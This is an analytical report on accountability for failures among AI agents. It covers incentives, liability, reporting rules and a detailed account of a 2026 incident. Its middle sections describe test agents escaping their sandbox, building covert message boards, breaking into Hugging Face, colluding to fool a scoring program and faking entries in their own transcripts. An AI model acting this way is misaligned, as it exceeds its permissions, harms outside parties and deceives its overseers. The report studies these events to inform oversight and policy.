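Developers say that the protection they can provide depends partly on what other developers do. Google writes that some of its measures would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". In its first policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, according to GovAI. Since February 2026, it has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic attributes the change to a "collective action problem", in which a careful company bears the burden of protections that its rivals can undo.

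In an invented example, ten firms have agents on the same platform. A failure between the agents would cost each firm $50 million, or $500 million in total. One firm can spend $3 million a year on a safeguard that cuts the yearly probability of the failure by two percentage points.

- The gain to all ten firms is 0.02 × $500 million = $10 million a year.
- The gain to the firm that pays is 0.02 × $50 million = $1 million a year.

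The safeguard is worth more than three times its cost to the ten firms together, but the firm that buys it loses $2 million a year. The other nine gain $9 million and pay nothing. Warning the firm about the danger would not change its decision, because nobody in this example is careless or badly informed.

The paying firm gains less if some of the harm falls on the public. If the ten firms bore only half of the loss, it would gain $500,000. Saeri and colleagues call this mismatch between responsibility for a risk and exposure to it a form of moral hazard.

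Several arrangements could change the sum:

| Arrangement | Firm's yearly gain | Firm's yearly cost | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 million | $3 million | −$2 million |
| Liability for 30% of the loss | $3 million | $3 million | 0 |
| Liability for the whole loss | $10 million | $3 million | +$7 million |
| Insurance of the firm's own share | $1 million | $3 million | −$2 million |
| Customers who bring $2.5 million in extra profit | $3.5 million | $3 million | +$0.5 million |
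| A common standard that splits the cost equally | $1 million | $0.3 million | +$0.7 million |

**Liability** makes the firm pay for harm to others, but only if claimants prove the firm's part in the failure. Suppose the firm pays the full $500 million when claimants succeed and bears only its own $50 million when they fail. The safeguard then saves the firm more than it costs only if claimants succeed in more than about 22% of cases. Liability also has little effect on a firm that cannot pay. If the firm could pay no more than $100 million before going bankrupt, the safeguard would save it at most $2 million a year.

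**Insurance** offers limited help. An insurer that covers only this firm's $50 million share would save an average of $1 million a year in claims from the safeguard, so it has no reason to offer a discount larger than that. An insurer that covers all ten firms would save $10 million a year and could profitably pay for the safeguard itself. But it would need to know that the safeguard cuts the risk by two percentage points, which is hard to estimate for failures that have rarely happened.

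Customers can close the gap if their business adds more than $2 million in profit. They must be able to tell which firms have the safeguard, but firms are often reluctant to disclose how their systems fail. A certificate from an independent tester could help.

**A common standard** is attractive when one safeguard protects everyone, since each firm pays $300,000 and gains $1 million. It is harder to sustain when every firm must install its own. Suppose the yearly probability starts at 25% and each of the ten safeguards removes two percentage points. If all the firms comply, each gains $10 million and pays $3 million, for a net gain of $7 million. A firm that drops out while the others comply gains $9 million and pays nothing, so the standard needs a penalty of more than $2 million a year, or a platform that excludes firms without the safeguard.

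Some safeguards, perhaps including a shared identity system, work only when every firm has them. The tenth firm then has a good reason to join, because its $3 million secures the whole benefit, including $10 million for itself. The firms mainly need confidence that the others will join too. Anthropic has made some commitments that apply when it can be confident that competitors are taking similar care.

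The example also leaves out competition. Bariach and Law imagine 100 fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the other ten return with the catch. If a careful firm loses business to faster rivals in the same way, its safeguard costs more than the $3 million the firm spends on it.

### Faults that firms repair without a law

The calculation changes when a firm bears the whole cost of a failure. The same $3 million safeguard then pays for itself if the failure would cost more than $150 million. Most faults are much smaller but far more frequent, and they waste work and drive away customers. If agents waste $10,000 of staff time every working day, a $1 million repair pays for itself in about five months.

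Anthropic's experiments suggest that developers repair such faults. Anthropic had groups of agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy computer game together. With 80 agents, Opus 4.6 proposed 980 changes to the shared code and Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876, but few made it into the game because they often conflicted. Newer models got most of their changes accepted. No regulator had demanded this improvement, and customers who pay for working code have an interest in it.

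The fix was sometimes superficial. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by having each agent stick to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared work extensively and got most changes accepted, and the games were still bad. Anthropic doubts that more intelligent models will naturally coordinate better. Still, keeping agents apart helps a firm whose agents would otherwise undo one another's work.

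Firms can also gain from making agents cooperate. In a search for security flaws, 45 Mythos Preview agents with a shared forum found 266, while agents working separately found 21. This comparison overstates the benefit of cooperation, because the group used about four times as much text and could search more widely. Within the code assigned to the separate agents, the two methods were about equally efficient, but they had only 12 flaws in common, so a firm could find more by using both methods than by using either alone.

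Commercial pressure is therefore most likely to make a firm fix miscoordination among its own agents, such as lost messages, duplicated work, contradictory instructions and overloaded queues. These faults are frequent and visible, and the firm that suffers from them can correct them. Platforms also have a reason to fix faults between their users' agents if those faults drive users away.

Collusion is different because firms profit from it at their customers' expense. A seller whose pricing agent learns to match its rivals' prices will see higher margins and may not look for a fault. A platform that takes a percentage of each sale may not object either. Firms also have less reason to prevent rare, large failures, since a firm that has never suffered one gets no complaints to act on, and most of the loss would fall on others. Ordinary business experience is therefore least likely to prevent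 the failures that could become a limited catastrophe.

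## How a failure between agents is noticed and traced to its causes

A company can learn from a failure only if somebody notices it and works out why it happened. Both are harder when more agents are involved. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and OpenAI took nine days to realise that its own agents were responsible. This case was relatively easy to investigate, because OpenAI ran all the agents and held most of the records.

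### Why more agents make diagnosis harder

When a single agent fails, an investigator can read all its instructions, messages and actions. But if a retailer's agent buys from a supplier's agent and pays through a bank's agent, each firm holds only part of that history, and there may be no record of what passed between the agents. Anita Srinivasan, a law student writing for the blog of the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, describes interactions between agents as typically opaque, unlogged and difficult to reconstruct.

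Investigators usually look for the point where somebody broke a rule, but there may be no such point, as in the driving experiment. They may also struggle to tell what an agent's instructions were, because agents give one another tasks. An agent may treat another agent's request as an order, even though no person gave that order.

Repeating the failure is harder too. An engineer can rerun a single suspect machine under the same conditions, but if the harm depended on a combination of agents, the engineer has to run them all together and change one thing at a time. Language models can also respond differently to the same input, so one rerun is weak evidence of the cause.

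### Dividing a loss of $90 million

Suppose three firms' trading agents, each doing what its owner wants, each sell a block of the same bond in the same minute. The market could absorb any two of the sales, but all three together make the price collapse, and a pension fund that has to sell that day loses $90 million.

Courts commonly ask whether a loss would have happened "but for" the defendant's action. Without firm A's sale, the fund would have lost nothing, so by this test A caused the full $90 million loss. So did B and C. If these amounts were shares of the blame, they would add up to $270 million, three times the actual loss. The test is meant to establish only whether a firm was a cause, so it can't be used to divide the loss among them.

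The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides the $90 million loss among the three firms. For every order in which their agents could act, the method charges the whole loss to the agent whose action completes it, then averages each agent's charges over all the orders. Three agents can act in six orders, and each comes last in two of them, so each firm's share is 2/6 × $90 million = $30 million.

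The answers change with the facts about the market. In every row of this table all three firms sell and the fund loses $90 million:

| What it takes to cause the loss | "But for" amounts for A, B and C ($ million) | Total | Shapley shares ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three sales | 90, 90, 90 | 270 | 30, 30, 30 |
| Any two sales | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 30, 30, 30 |
| A's large sale and either of the others | 90, 0, 0 | 90 | 60, 15, 15 |

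If at least three firms sell and any two of the sales are enough to cause the failure, each firm can truthfully say that its own sale made no difference. Courts usually require that a defendant's act made a difference, but they have long made exceptions for such cases, as when two fires merge and either would have burned down the house. To apply these exceptions, somebody must still establish how many causes there were and how large each one was.

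To calculate Shapley shares, an investigator needs to know what would have happened under every combination of sales. There are eight combinations for three agents, including the one in which nobody sells, and more than a million for twenty.

The Shapley value also doesn't account for fault. If A had ignored a warning that other firms were about to sell, most people would want it to pay more than $30 million. And a division that looks fair afterwards can leave firms with the weak incentives described in the previous section. A firm that expects to pay $30 million has no reason to spend $40 million on a precaution, even one that would prevent the whole loss. If each firm expected to pay the full $90 million, it would have a reason to take the precaution, but all three might then do so and together spend $120 million to prevent a $90 million loss.

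### Which firm is liable

Srinivasan argues that current liability law assumes one agent with identifiable people behind it. Three bodies of law could cover a failure between agents, but each is hard to apply to such a failure.

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product, but none of the three trading agents is defective. The law also has rules for products assembled from other companies' parts, but they assume that the assembler chose the parts in advance. Some agents select other companies' agents while they work. A court would have to decide whether the developer of such an agent had "assembled" a product whose parts it never chose.

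Agency law makes an employer responsible for what an employee does within the job. This works for each bond sale individually, because each firm authorised its own agent to trade, but nobody authorised the three sales together. In a longer chain, where a firm's agent passes work to a second company's agent, which calls a third, the firm may not know that the third agent exists.

**Joint liability** lets a claimant hold several wrongdoers responsible for the same loss, but the pension fund would first have to show that selling the bond was wrongful. It would also need evidence of each agent's part in the loss, and Srinivasan points out that most systems do not record what agents pass to one another.

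California's AB 316, a law in force since January 2026, prevents a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Each of the three firms would lose that defense but could still blame the other two.

Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a record of every handoff between agents, showing which agent acted, what it received, what it produced and who built it. Each agent would also need an identity that leads back to its developer. Legislators would then have to choose how to divide liability, and she offers three options. In the bond example, assuming a court finds all three firms equally at fault, they would work as follows:

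| Rule | All three firms can pay | Firm C is bankrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | The fund can collect $90 million from any one firm, which then pursues the others | The fund still collects $90 million from A and B |
| Proportional fault | Each firm pays $30 million | The fund collects $60 million |
| Presumption against the developer of the coordinating agent | No agent coordinated the sales, so the presumption has no target | The same |

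Joint and several liability places the smallest burden on a victim who cannot see inside the firms' systems. It can be harsh on a firm that played a small part, but it also gives firms a reason to avoid agents whose owners could not pay for an accident.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators in September 2026 that existing negligence and product-liability law might cover some of these cases. According to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, he expected "a lot of confusing case law" and preferred a clear statute. He urged lawmakers to consider strict liability when agents cause injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. Victims would then be owed compensation without having to prove that each firm was careless. Strict liability would not settle how the firms divide that compensation, and it would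 probably not help a pension fund whose loss was purely financial.

### How OpenAI discovered the attack

The Hugging Face incident began with ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use security flaws in software. OpenAI ran the test in an environment it meant to keep closed off from the internet, and switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) records what the company's staff noticed and when.

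The first sign came during training, two months before the attack. On 12 May an agent that needed a missing file left a note in a software service that many agents shared, asking whether another agent could upload the file. Other agents found such notes and began to answer, which gradually turned the service into a message board. On 26 May an OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.

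On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the service to exchange messages, but the staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop. On 4 July the agents' heavy use made the service unavailable. Responders investigated the next day and found that agents had taken control of it, so they took it offline, rebuilt it and restricted what agents could do there. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

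By 8 July agents had set up a new message board and again left their test environment. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an unknown attacker had got in. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked the company whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July another alert led OpenAI's staff back to ExploitGym. This time agents were breaking into OpenAI's own systems, and nobody connected the alert with the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended six days earlier. During the cleanup, responders found login credentials for Hugging Face in files the agents had saved. On 20 July they warned Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials because its attacker had stolen them. Hugging Face's records also contained the name of an OpenAI server and an outside account that the agents had used.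 Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this exchange his favourite detail because OpenAI learned that it was the attacker when it tried to warn the victim.

Fifty-five days passed between the first sighting of the message board and the discovery of what it had led to. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI says in its own report that the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not understand the board's significance in early July. One team had seen the board in May and another had linked it to ExploitGym in June, but they had not combined what they knew, even though they worked at the same company.

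The July responders treated the problem as a broken and compromised server. Rebuilding the server was a sensible repair for that problem, but it did little about the agents' habit of looking for one another.

The final diagnosis also depended on luck. The alert of 19 July came from a later episode that had played no part in the attack. If the agents in that episode had not misbehaved, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find out. The match required two companies to compare records within days. Both were willing, but two firms that expected to sue each other might have been slower.

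OpenAI has since expanded a system that searches models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. It says the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the claim after it knew what to look for. An alert alone is probably not enough, since staff received warnings in May and June and let the tests continue.

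### What the agents were doing

OpenAI's account is one of two detailed reports, both published on 26 August 2026. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who spent six days at OpenAI. Two of them work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

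About 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, while METR's president later testified that it had launched about 10,000. At most about one in eight therefore used the board. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public.

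Many of the agents had tasks that could not be solved. ExploitGym asked each agent to break into a program through a particular flaw, and some of those flaws do not allow a break-in. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to produce a passing answer, but they believed the scoring program would read the record of their work and disqualify them. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed. Instead they started large joint projects to deceive the scoring program. Some agents took risks that would probably ruin their own chances of passing, because the results could help the others.

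One agent became an important organiser and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work from it, directly or indirectly. Other agents also organised work, and a different one became an important coordinator of the attack, so investigators looking for a single ringleader would have found several.

The two reports differ on why the agents chose Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to their tasks, and a Hugging Face employee who examined the attack told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked, since many already knew their tasks had no solution. This matters for prevention because a company can keep answers away from agents that want them, but doing so will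 not stop agents that want to understand the scoring program.

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined it. Many recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but thought it would help the group. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that judged the activity malicious and decided not to take part, but the attack went ahead without it. No single agent's choice is likely to have made a difference, as in the version of the bond example where any two sales are enough.

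The attack is better classed as collusion, since agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart cooperated at another company's expense. It is not a pure interaction failure, because hundreds of agents individually did things that their instructions ruled out. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached some results that no single agent could have reached alone, though they say it is hard to know how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

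### How far the evidence can be trusted

Wijk and colleagues had better records than most investigators of a failure between agents could expect. They had 1.2 million entries from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. To check for gaps, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had sent each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, although parts of many transcripts were missing.

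Having fewer records had misled them. For the first two of their three visits, they had only about 285 transcripts, and they thought a word that appeared throughout the messages referred to a phase of a project. On the third visit, with far more transcripts, they learned that it was part of an agent's name. An investigator who can see only one company's side of a failure between several companies could make the same kind of mistake, without the additional records needed to correct it.

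The agents had also faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts, so that an agent appeared to run one command while it ran another. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out better fakes, which would be hard to spot. The agents seem to have meant to fool the scoring program rather than human investigators, but the fakes damage the record just as much.

The team of three had six days to study more than a thousand very long transcripts, so AI agents did most of the reading. The agents used about $400,000 worth of computing credits and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent missed a large amount of data for a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would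 have noticed if it had.

OpenAI set the limits of the investigation and could remove non-public information from the published report. The investigators took no payment apart from the computing credits. They say that OpenAI withheld nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. The more serious limit is the investigation's narrow scope. The investigators examined what the agents did from 7 to 13 July and only briefly covered the two weeks before. Their remit excluded how training had produced the behaviour, how well the safeguards worked and how OpenAI's staff responded.

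According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had earlier called for broader inquiries, which could take weeks or months, to trace such behaviour to its origins in training. The public relies mainly on OpenAI's own account of the decisions that people made in May, June and early July. OpenAI's list of key technical events has no entry between 13 and 19 July, so it gives little information about what the agents did in the days after the attack.

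### When reasoning becomes unreadable

The reasoning that the models wrote before they acted was the most useful evidence. Hugging Face's logs could show what an intruder did on its servers, but only the reasoning could show that the agents knew they were doing wrong, or that they were after the scoring program. The reasoning was probably also the most reliable evidence, because the agents worked hard to falsify the record of their actions but did not seem to try to disguise their thoughts, apparently because they did not expect the scoring program to read them.

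Investigators may not be able to rely for long on AI systems communicating in a form they can read. At the Senate hearing where Ohm spoke, a senator asked Marius Hobbhahn, the head of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, how far AI systems were from communicating in a form that people could no longer clearly understand. "Minus 12 months," he answered, as Liu reports. He said that the year before, researchers had studied an OpenAI model whose reasoning was partly not in English and not fully understandable to people.

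Hobbhahn wants developers to keep models' reasoning open to human inspection. He knows of no reliable technical solution if people can no longer inspect it. A developer could train a second model to translate that reasoning, but he called this "a very brittle solution". An investigator would also have to trust the translator.

His example concerns one model, and the July transcripts show that investigators can still learn a great deal from written reasoning. But Wijk and colleagues were unsure what some passages in them meant, and the agents' messages were strings of abbreviations that made little sense without context. If reasoning does become unreadable, investigators will be left with the records of messages and actions, which agents have already tried to falsify.

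The problem is worse when the agents belong to different companies. OpenAI treats its models' raw reasoning as a trade secret and allowed Wijk and colleagues to publish only thirty extracts from it. A company seems very unlikely to give all of its models' reasoning to a competitor whose agent was involved in the same accident.

### An unplanned collective or a badly run test

People disagree mostly about which of the incident's many causes deserves attention. On one reading, the agents' collective behaviour was the new and dangerous element. OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. It attributes the attack to a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that persist for a very long time, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their goal.

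The other reading is that human decisions caused the incident. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, wrote to Congress on 29 July that it "arose from decisions OpenAI made". Tech Policy Press' *The OpenAI Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* also argues that OpenAI chose to build a system with these abilities, set the conditions and goals of the test, and deliberately left safeguards off.

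These readings lead to different remedies. People who worry about how agents behave as a group will want developers to test them in groups, block unapproved channels between them and train them to resist messages from strangers. Those who blame a company's decisions will want outside oversight and legal liability, so that a company has to justify a dangerous test beforehand or pay for it later.

OpenAI can fairly defend switching off the filters that would make the model refuse, because a developer has to do this to find out the most harm a model could do. But that is a reason to build a stronger enclosure, and it does not explain why the test continued after 27 June.

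The evidence supports changes of both kinds:

| Change | Evidence that it would have helped | Reading it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Remove tasks that cannot be solved | 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were ones no model had solved | Human decisions |
| Stop the test on 27 June | Staff had already linked the message board to the test | Human decisions |
| Give agents the instructions and software that customers' agents use | In OpenAI's early experiments, this cut attacks on infrastructure by a factor of more than 100 | Human decisions |
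| Block unapproved communication | The group reached results that single agents probably could not | Collective behaviour |
| Train agents to resist other agents' requests | More than 90% of the established agents on the board joined the attack | Collective behaviour |

Any one of these changes might have prevented the attack or made it much smaller, which is the $270 million problem again. Both sides can correctly show that the attack would not have happened without the cause they each care about, but this does not make the other cause unimportant.

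The explanation that focuses on human decisions is more convincing about who should have prevented the attack, because only OpenAI's staff could have cancelled the test, and they had at least two chances to do so. The explanation that focuses on the agents as a group is more useful for deciding what investigators should look for next time, because the responders in early July saw a compromised server but missed the group of agents behind it. OpenAI's plans draw on both explanations. It has tightened the test environment and given staff clearer authority to stop a test, and it plans to treat unauthorised coordination between agents as a reason to raise the alarm.

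Which reading is right makes little difference to who can be sued, because one company ran all the agents. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI on 29 September under California's computer-access law. It seeks a court order against further unauthorised access, not damages. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit". If 20 companies had each run 35 of the 700 attacking agents, each company could have argued that the attack would have gone ahead without its agents.

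## Which failures become public, and what the reporting rules require

The public learned of the attack on Hugging Face within days because Hugging Face announced it, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Most other agent incidents in 2026 took months to become public, some only after outsiders published their findings. Reporting laws played a small part because most do not apply yet or cover only much more serious harm.

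### Why a company speaks or stays silent

A company that discovers a failure in its own agents usually loses by announcing it, because customers may leave and anyone the agents harmed learns whom to sue. If the company stays silent, it avoids these losses unless somebody else reveals the failure, in which case it also looks dishonest.

Suppose disclosing a failure would cost a company €10 million, and exposure by someone else would cost it €40 million. Staying silent then has the lower expected cost as long as the chance of exposure is below 25%. That chance is higher if an outside victim might speak first or a journalist starts asking questions.

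A legal duty to report adds a fine to the cost of exposure. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, which could bring the total cost of exposure to €640 million. Silence would then be cheaper than reporting only if the chance of exposure were below about 1.6%. The fine discourages silence only if the duty to report clearly covers the event.

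OpenAI faced a choice of this kind in 2026. From 11 May to 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German website for software developers, as a message board. Four researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026). The agents saved results, sent one another links and answers, and left hints for later agents. Some also tried to get around their restrictions or exploit security flaws in the site. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

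OpenAI officials knew about the episode and chose not to disclose it, according to a Reuters report published in The Business Times as *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. The company later said that the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. That reading is defensible because the agents stole nothing and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. But outsiders cannot check whether a new case resembles earlier ones if they don't know about it.

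The researchers published their findings on 4 September, and OpenAI acknowledged the episode the next day. The researchers had rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. Outsiders have no such record when agents exchange messages inside a company's private systems.

A company that suffers a break-in has its own logs and a reason to complain. Motorists who pay a few cents too much because pricing programs have learned to match one another have neither, so the public record probably understates collusion more than hacking.

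### How long disclosure took

The table shows eight incidents of 2026. Where only the month of an event is known, the delay is a range.

| Incident | Event | Discovery by the company | Disclosure | Delay from event | What prompted disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents share files online | April | Unknown | 16 September | 139 to 168 days | OpenAI's new disclosure policy |
| Anthropic models in tests | From April | Unknown | 30 July | 91 to 120 days for the earliest | Probably the Hugging Face attack |
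| OpenAI agents on DseWiki | 11 May to 2 July | Weeks before disclosure | 4 September | 116 days from the start | Outside researchers |
| OpenAI agents on RubyGems | May | Unknown | 11 September | 103 to 133 days | Outside researchers |
| Google test | May | Unknown | September | 93 to 152 days | A newspaper report |
| Australian Medicare portal | June | August | Government told 10 September | 72 to 101 days | Unknown |
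| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | 16 July by the victim, 21 July by OpenAI | 5 and 10 days from the start | The victim's announcement |
| Meta | Months before disclosure | Unknown | 5 August | Too few dates | Unknown |

Apart from the attack on Hugging Face, every case with usable dates took at least ten weeks to become public. These figures probably understate the problem, because they exclude failures that are still secret.

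A failure that harms an outside victim does not always become public quickly. Anthropic's models also hacked outside systems, and the earliest of those cases took about three months or more to come out. The victim has to notice the break-in and be willing to announce it. Disclosure by one company can also help uncover failures at others. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) notes that after the Hugging Face attack, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed.

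The delays include both the time a company takes to notice a failure and the time it then waits before telling anyone. In the Medicare case, the dates separate the two reasonably well: discovery took between 32 and 91 days, and telling the government took another 10 to 40. A reporting deadline shortens only the second period, because it usually runs from when the company learns of the incident. A 15-day limit would have brought the Medicare report forward by at most 25 days.

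Agents clearly acted on one another in three of the eight cases: the Hugging Face attack, the wiki and the file sharing in April. In the April case, OpenAI had told a group of agents to complete a workbook together using only local files, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. The agents struggled to pass files to one another, so one uploaded the files to the public internet and sent the others a link.

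The case at RubyGems, a registry where programmers share software, involved several agents, but it is unclear whether they cooperated. Independent researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had tried to exploit a security flaw there. OpenAI said the agents had carried out harmless tasks and retrieved public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. There is no clear evidence that interaction between agents caused the Anthropic, Google, Meta or Medicare cases. None of the eight cases is clearly an interaction failure in the strict sense, since in the best-documented ones individual agents broke rules.

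### The EU's rule for high-risk systems

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. Gazeta Prawna's *Firma wykryła groźny błąd AI. Sam restart systemu nie wystarczy* sets out what makes an incident serious. The system must directly or indirectly lead to one of these outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
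- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or finds one reasonably likely, and no later than 15 days after it learns of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first and add to it later, which matters for failures between agents because their causes take longer to establish. A firm that only uses the system must tell the provider what it knows.

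The 2026 Digital Omnibus amendments have in practice postponed the reporting duty in Article 73. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the obligations for high-risk systems in fields such as employment and education moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems covered by existing EU product-safety law, the obligations start on 2 August 2028. Even if Article 73 formally kept its original date, it would bind almost nobody until the rules on high-risk systems apply. Systems in the first group that are already on the market by December 2027 may also be exempt unless their providers substantially modify them afterwards.

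### The EU's rule for the most capable models

Article 55 already imposes a separate duty on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets more precise deadlines. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The developer then sends an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

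The AI Act exempts research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and legal experts disagree about how far the reporting duty applies when a model escapes a closed test and affects real systems. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model, but some ran on one that OpenAI sells, so the company would have had trouble arguing that the attack involved no product on the market.

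Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argues that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack but may not cover future incidents. OpenAI did report that attack. Accounts differ on whether it also reported the wiki incident. TNW and others wrote in September that it had, but Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* states that it had not. The Commission's spokesman, as quoted by Infobae, had confirmed only that "an incident report" had arrived from OpenAI, and he may have meant the one about Hugging Face. Euractiv's version seems more likely because it appeared later and distinguishes the incidents. The Commission also told Euractiv that it had received no formal report on RubyGems.

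The wiki case is hard to fit into the legal definition of a serious incident. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, observes that nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and chatter on a dormant site falls far short of serious harm to property. Developers have commercial reasons to interpret the threshold narrowly. The code's statement that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing" is meant to weaken one of those reasons.

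The code also mentions near misses three times, although the Act never does. For example, developers must reassess their safety frameworks if serious incidents or near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable. But they do not have to report near misses to the regulator.

### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", and Illinois's SB 315 uses the same definition of the term. Three of the four types of incident require actual harm: theft of or tampering with a model that leads to death or injury, loss of control that leads to death or injury, and a catastrophe. A catastrophe means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.

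The fourth trigger is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied it to the Hugging Face attack and found three conditions that all have to hold:

1. The model used deceptive techniques against its developer. Arnold and Llerena were unsure in July, when little was public. The later finding that agents had faked entries in their own records makes this condition easier to meet.
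2. The deception occurred outside a test designed to elicit it. This is arguably true, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking ability.
3. The deception demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe. This is the hardest to show, since the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

A developer might need weeks of investigation to settle these points. Arnold and Llerena object that the law requires a report only after they are settled, even though the report was supposed to help settle them. The report needs little more than a date and a short summary.

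The duties compare as follows:

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Harm involving several providers' agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, in practice from December 2027 | Death or other serious harm, direct or indirect | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | Possibly, but each provider reports only on its own system |
| EU, Article 55 and code | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Similar harm; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | Possibly, with the same limit |
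| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Injury, catastrophe or dangerous deception | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Partly, if one model contributed materially to a single catastrophe |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | The same as California | 72 hours | The same as California |

In the previous section's example, three firms' trading agents together cost a pension fund $90 million. Such a failure could go unreported under all four rules. Trading software is not on the EU's list of high-risk uses, so Article 73 would probably not apply. The loss is less than a tenth of the American threshold, and nobody was hurt. Article 55 might apply if a financial loss counts as serious harm to property, but the duty to report would fall on the developers of the underlying models, who may never hear about the loss. The three trading firms would not have to report anything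 under these rules.

A larger loss would not necessarily qualify as a catastrophe under California's definition, which requires the damage to arise from a single incident. If pricing agents overcharged ten million customers by $150 each, the total would be $1.5 billion, but it would be spread over millions of separate sales. The definition also covers only certain kinds of dangerous conduct, which probably do not include price-fixing.

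### Did the EU answer its critics?

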